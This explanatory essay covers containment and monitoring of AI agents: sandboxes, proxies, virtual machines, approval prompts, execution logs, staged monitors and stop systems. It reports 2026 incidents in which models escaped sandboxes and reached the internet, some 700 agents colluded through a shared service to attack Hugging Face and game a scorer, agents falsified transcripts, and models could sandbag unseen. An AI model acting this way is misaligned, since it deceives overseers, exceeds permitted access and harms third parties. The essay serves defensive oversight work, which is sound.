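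An agent that runs code needs limits on file access and network connections. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, describes a sandbox for Claude Code that enforces both through the operating system. Commands can change files only in the current project folder. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows connections to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. The limits also apply to any script or program a command starts.

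The limits on an agent's network and file access depend on each other. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out the user's private login keys. Without the file limit, it could change system files to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

The sandbox doesn't prevent harm within its limits. An agent can still delete the project it is working on or send data out through an approved site. For example, a coding agent allowed to upload to GitHub could put private code in a public repository. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network paths led Anthropic to revise its designs.

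A proxy can narrow this gap by checking what the agent does on an approved site. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox contains only a limited credential, and the user's real GitHub login stays outside. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks that the code is going to the permitted branch, then adds the real login and forwards the request.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

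Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code compares several strengths of isolation, from a sandbox around single commands to a separate virtual machine. A sandboxed process runs on the user's normal operating system under extra restrictions. A container has its own view of files and running programs, but usually shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware.

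A program can escape a process sandbox or a container through a flaw in the shared kernel. Escaping a virtual machine is harder, because the program normally has to break the software that simulates the hardware. Virtual machines also use more memory, start more slowly and need more setup.

Even virtual machines can fail against strong models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes tests in which the company's strongest models attacked its containment and found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Isolation also does little about services that agents share. If a hundred agents in separate virtual machines all install software from one server, that server connects them.

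### Approval prompts

By default, Claude Code can read files but asks permission before changing them or running commands, except for a few safe commands such as `echo`. A person who reads these requests can catch mistakes that no fixed rule covers, such as deleting the only copy of a file that the agent has permission to edit. But when almost every request is harmless, users start to click "approve" out of habit, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

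In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay within its limits no longer need approval. Suppose a user gets 100 prompts a day, one of them for a harmful action, and has the patience to read only ten, chosen at random, properly. The chance of reading the harmful one is 10%. If the sandbox cuts the prompts to 16, the chance rises to 10/16, or about 63%. This assumes that the harmful action still triggers a prompt, which it won't if it stays within the sandbox's limits.

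The 84% figure is based on the number of prompts, so it doesn't measure safety directly. Anthropic gives no figures for harmful actions with and without the sandbox, or for how carefully its staff read the remaining prompts. The sandbox's main benefit may be that it still limits the agent when nobody is paying attention.

Sandboxes also need new configuration for each added capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes. Users who tire of both prompts and configuration can turn off all permission checks, which Anthropic describes as unsafe in most situations.

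### What the conversation leaves out

A log of the conversation between the model and the scaffold is enough to reconstruct what happened if the agent makes one tool call at a time, but not if it works in code mode, where a script calls the tools. Suppose the shop's agent writes a script that finds late orders and refunds each one. The conversation contains the script and a final line such as "100 refunds paid", but not the orders, the amounts or the data the script used to select the orders.

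Approval has the same problem. A staff member who approves the script can see a loop but not which customers will get money, because that depends on data the script has not fetched yet. In Anthropic's version of code mode, the developer's application carries out each tool call, so it can check and record every refund and ask for approval above a certain amount. A script that contacts the payment service directly skips these checks, and only the network proxy or the payment service itself can record the individual requests.

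Overseers therefore need logs from the execution environment as well as the conversation. The conversation shows what the user wanted and what the model wrote, while the execution log shows which programs ran, which files they changed and which services they contacted. If the script reports 100 refunds and the payment service recorded 103, the execution log can help explain the difference. These logs should be stored where the agent can't edit them. They can also undo one benefit of code mode, since customer data that never reached the model may end up in a log that many employees can read. Recording order numbers and amounts but not email addresses avoids some of this exposure.

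MCP's trace identifiers help connect these records across services. But the trace stops at any service that doesn't pass on the identifier, and a program that bypasses the usual route may leave no record.

### Monitoring long runs

People can't read all these logs. OpenAI, for instance, had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a staged, automated monitoring system. Detectors that need little computation inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that need more. The investigators examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored.

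The stages are necessary because harmful steps are rare. Suppose agents take a million steps a day and ten are harmful. A first detector that catches 90% of harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag about 10,000 harmless steps and 9 harmful ones. If a second stage dismisses 99% of the flagged harmless steps and keeps 90% of the harmful ones, people review about 108 steps, of which 8 are harmful. That workload is manageable, but the system has missed two of the ten harmful steps.

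Judging each step separately also misses harm that develops over many steps. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub, a part of the task that earlier models had given up on. A retry after a failed connection looks like ordinary troubleshooting, and the model's intention becomes clear only from the longer sequence.

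OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by rerunning a small set of internal tasks where a model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. Because OpenAI chose tasks with known problems, the result doesn't show how well the system would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

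### Stopping a run

An alert is useful only if it leads to action in time. On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). While working on a research question, the model sent a query to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

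OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model involved and to start a new run with more alignment work. In November it published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its controls from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes the main measures for research:

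- Frontier training runs with no live internet access. Sandboxes, virtual machines and a network boundary around the whole computing cluster enforce this.
- Groups of OpenAI's strongest models continually test whether they can break out.
- Monitors cover all use of frontier models. If they detect that a model has reached the internet, they alert security staff and stop the job automatically.
- A central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

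The central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* acts on the software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room itself fails, model output stops. This is the safer default, although it means a fault in one system can interrupt a lot of research.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automatic trigger gives the order. In September, two and a half hours passed between the acknowledged alert and the stop, so a reliable automatic trigger would have helped more than a faster halt. In August, OpenAI already had a rule that staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of one of the most serious alerts. If the September alert was in that category, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

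Stopping the model also doesn't undo what the agent has done. A script that has started paying refunds may keep running after the model stops, so the operator has to stop the script too. Any refunds already paid have to be corrected separately.

Cutting off a model's internet access suits training better than everyday work. When OpenAI's employees start using a new model, it can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment, automatic filters and monitoring. It generally requires employees using its coding agent to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user. The shop can't fully isolate its customer-service agent either, because the agent needs the order system and the payment service to be of much use.

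### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their limits on a much larger scale. The company was running cybersecurity tests in which each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had not permitted the agents to exchange messages or reach the internet, but many did both through a shared internal service for installing software. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

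METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated this way, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The investigators, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

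Impossible tasks were an important cause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A scaffold can reduce the pressure these tasks create by letting an agent report that it can't complete a task, but this helps only if training doesn't reward the agent for continuing regardless of the consequences.

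OpenAI had early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled an outage of the shared service in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their team rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed. Agents had a new message board by 8 July, but the security alert that led OpenAI to find the attack did not come until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. At the time, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run with tools.

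The incident also shows why logs need protection from the agent. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, for example by making it look as if they had run a different command. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale. An execution log outside the agents' control could have recorded the commands that actually ran.

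The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and couldn't read everything, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. A small part of the relevant activity was missing from their data. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text.

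### How the two incidents are related

The July attack and the September escape were separate events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees unauthorised messages and internet access |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and attack Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI discovers the activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and new safeguards |
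| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports on the attack |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes *Managing frontier AI risk* |

METR's report doesn't cover the September escape, which happened almost four weeks after it came out. The September pause was a response to that escape, not to the July attack. The August pause did follow the July attack, but OpenAI also had evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The company told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026).

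After the July incident, OpenAI isolated its training environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. The September escape showed that the isolation still had a gap, but monitoring caught the problem within minutes instead of days. Detection may have been faster partly because the September case was simpler, with no large group of agents working together. The November measures respond to both incidents.

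### Poor work in a complete record

Even a complete and accurate log can fail to reveal a problem if the agent does nothing forbidden. For example, a model might deliberately do worse work on some tasks without saying so.

A monitor can look for a connection to a forbidden website, but poor work has no such clear sign. An agent that deliberately abandons a working solution can leave much the same log as one that wrongly thinks the solution has failed. The model's written reasoning may reveal the difference if it includes the reason for abandoning the solution. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tests, during training and before release, how easy its models are to monitor. A model that writes out its intention to cheat counts as easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

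Suppose a model completes 16% of difficult coding tasks of one kind but holds back on another kind, and completes only 10% of equally difficult tasks there. A single failure reveals little, since the model fails most tasks of both kinds. The gap becomes visible only across many tasks. For two separate groups of n tasks each, the standard error of the difference between 10% and 16% is

√((0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84)/n).

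Testers need roughly 490 independent tasks in each group to detect a 6-point difference 80% of the time, because this requires a standard error of about 2.1 points. Even a detailed log of a single run cannot provide this evidence.

An open refusal is easier to deal with, because it appears in the log and the user can give the task to someone else. Overseers have to check the work itself to find hidden failures. If the shop's agent mishandles 10% of complaints, a random sample of 50 will include at least one mishandled complaint 99.5% of the time. The shop can then correct the mistake, but it would need to compare many similar complaints to learn whether the agent is less careful with some kinds than with others.
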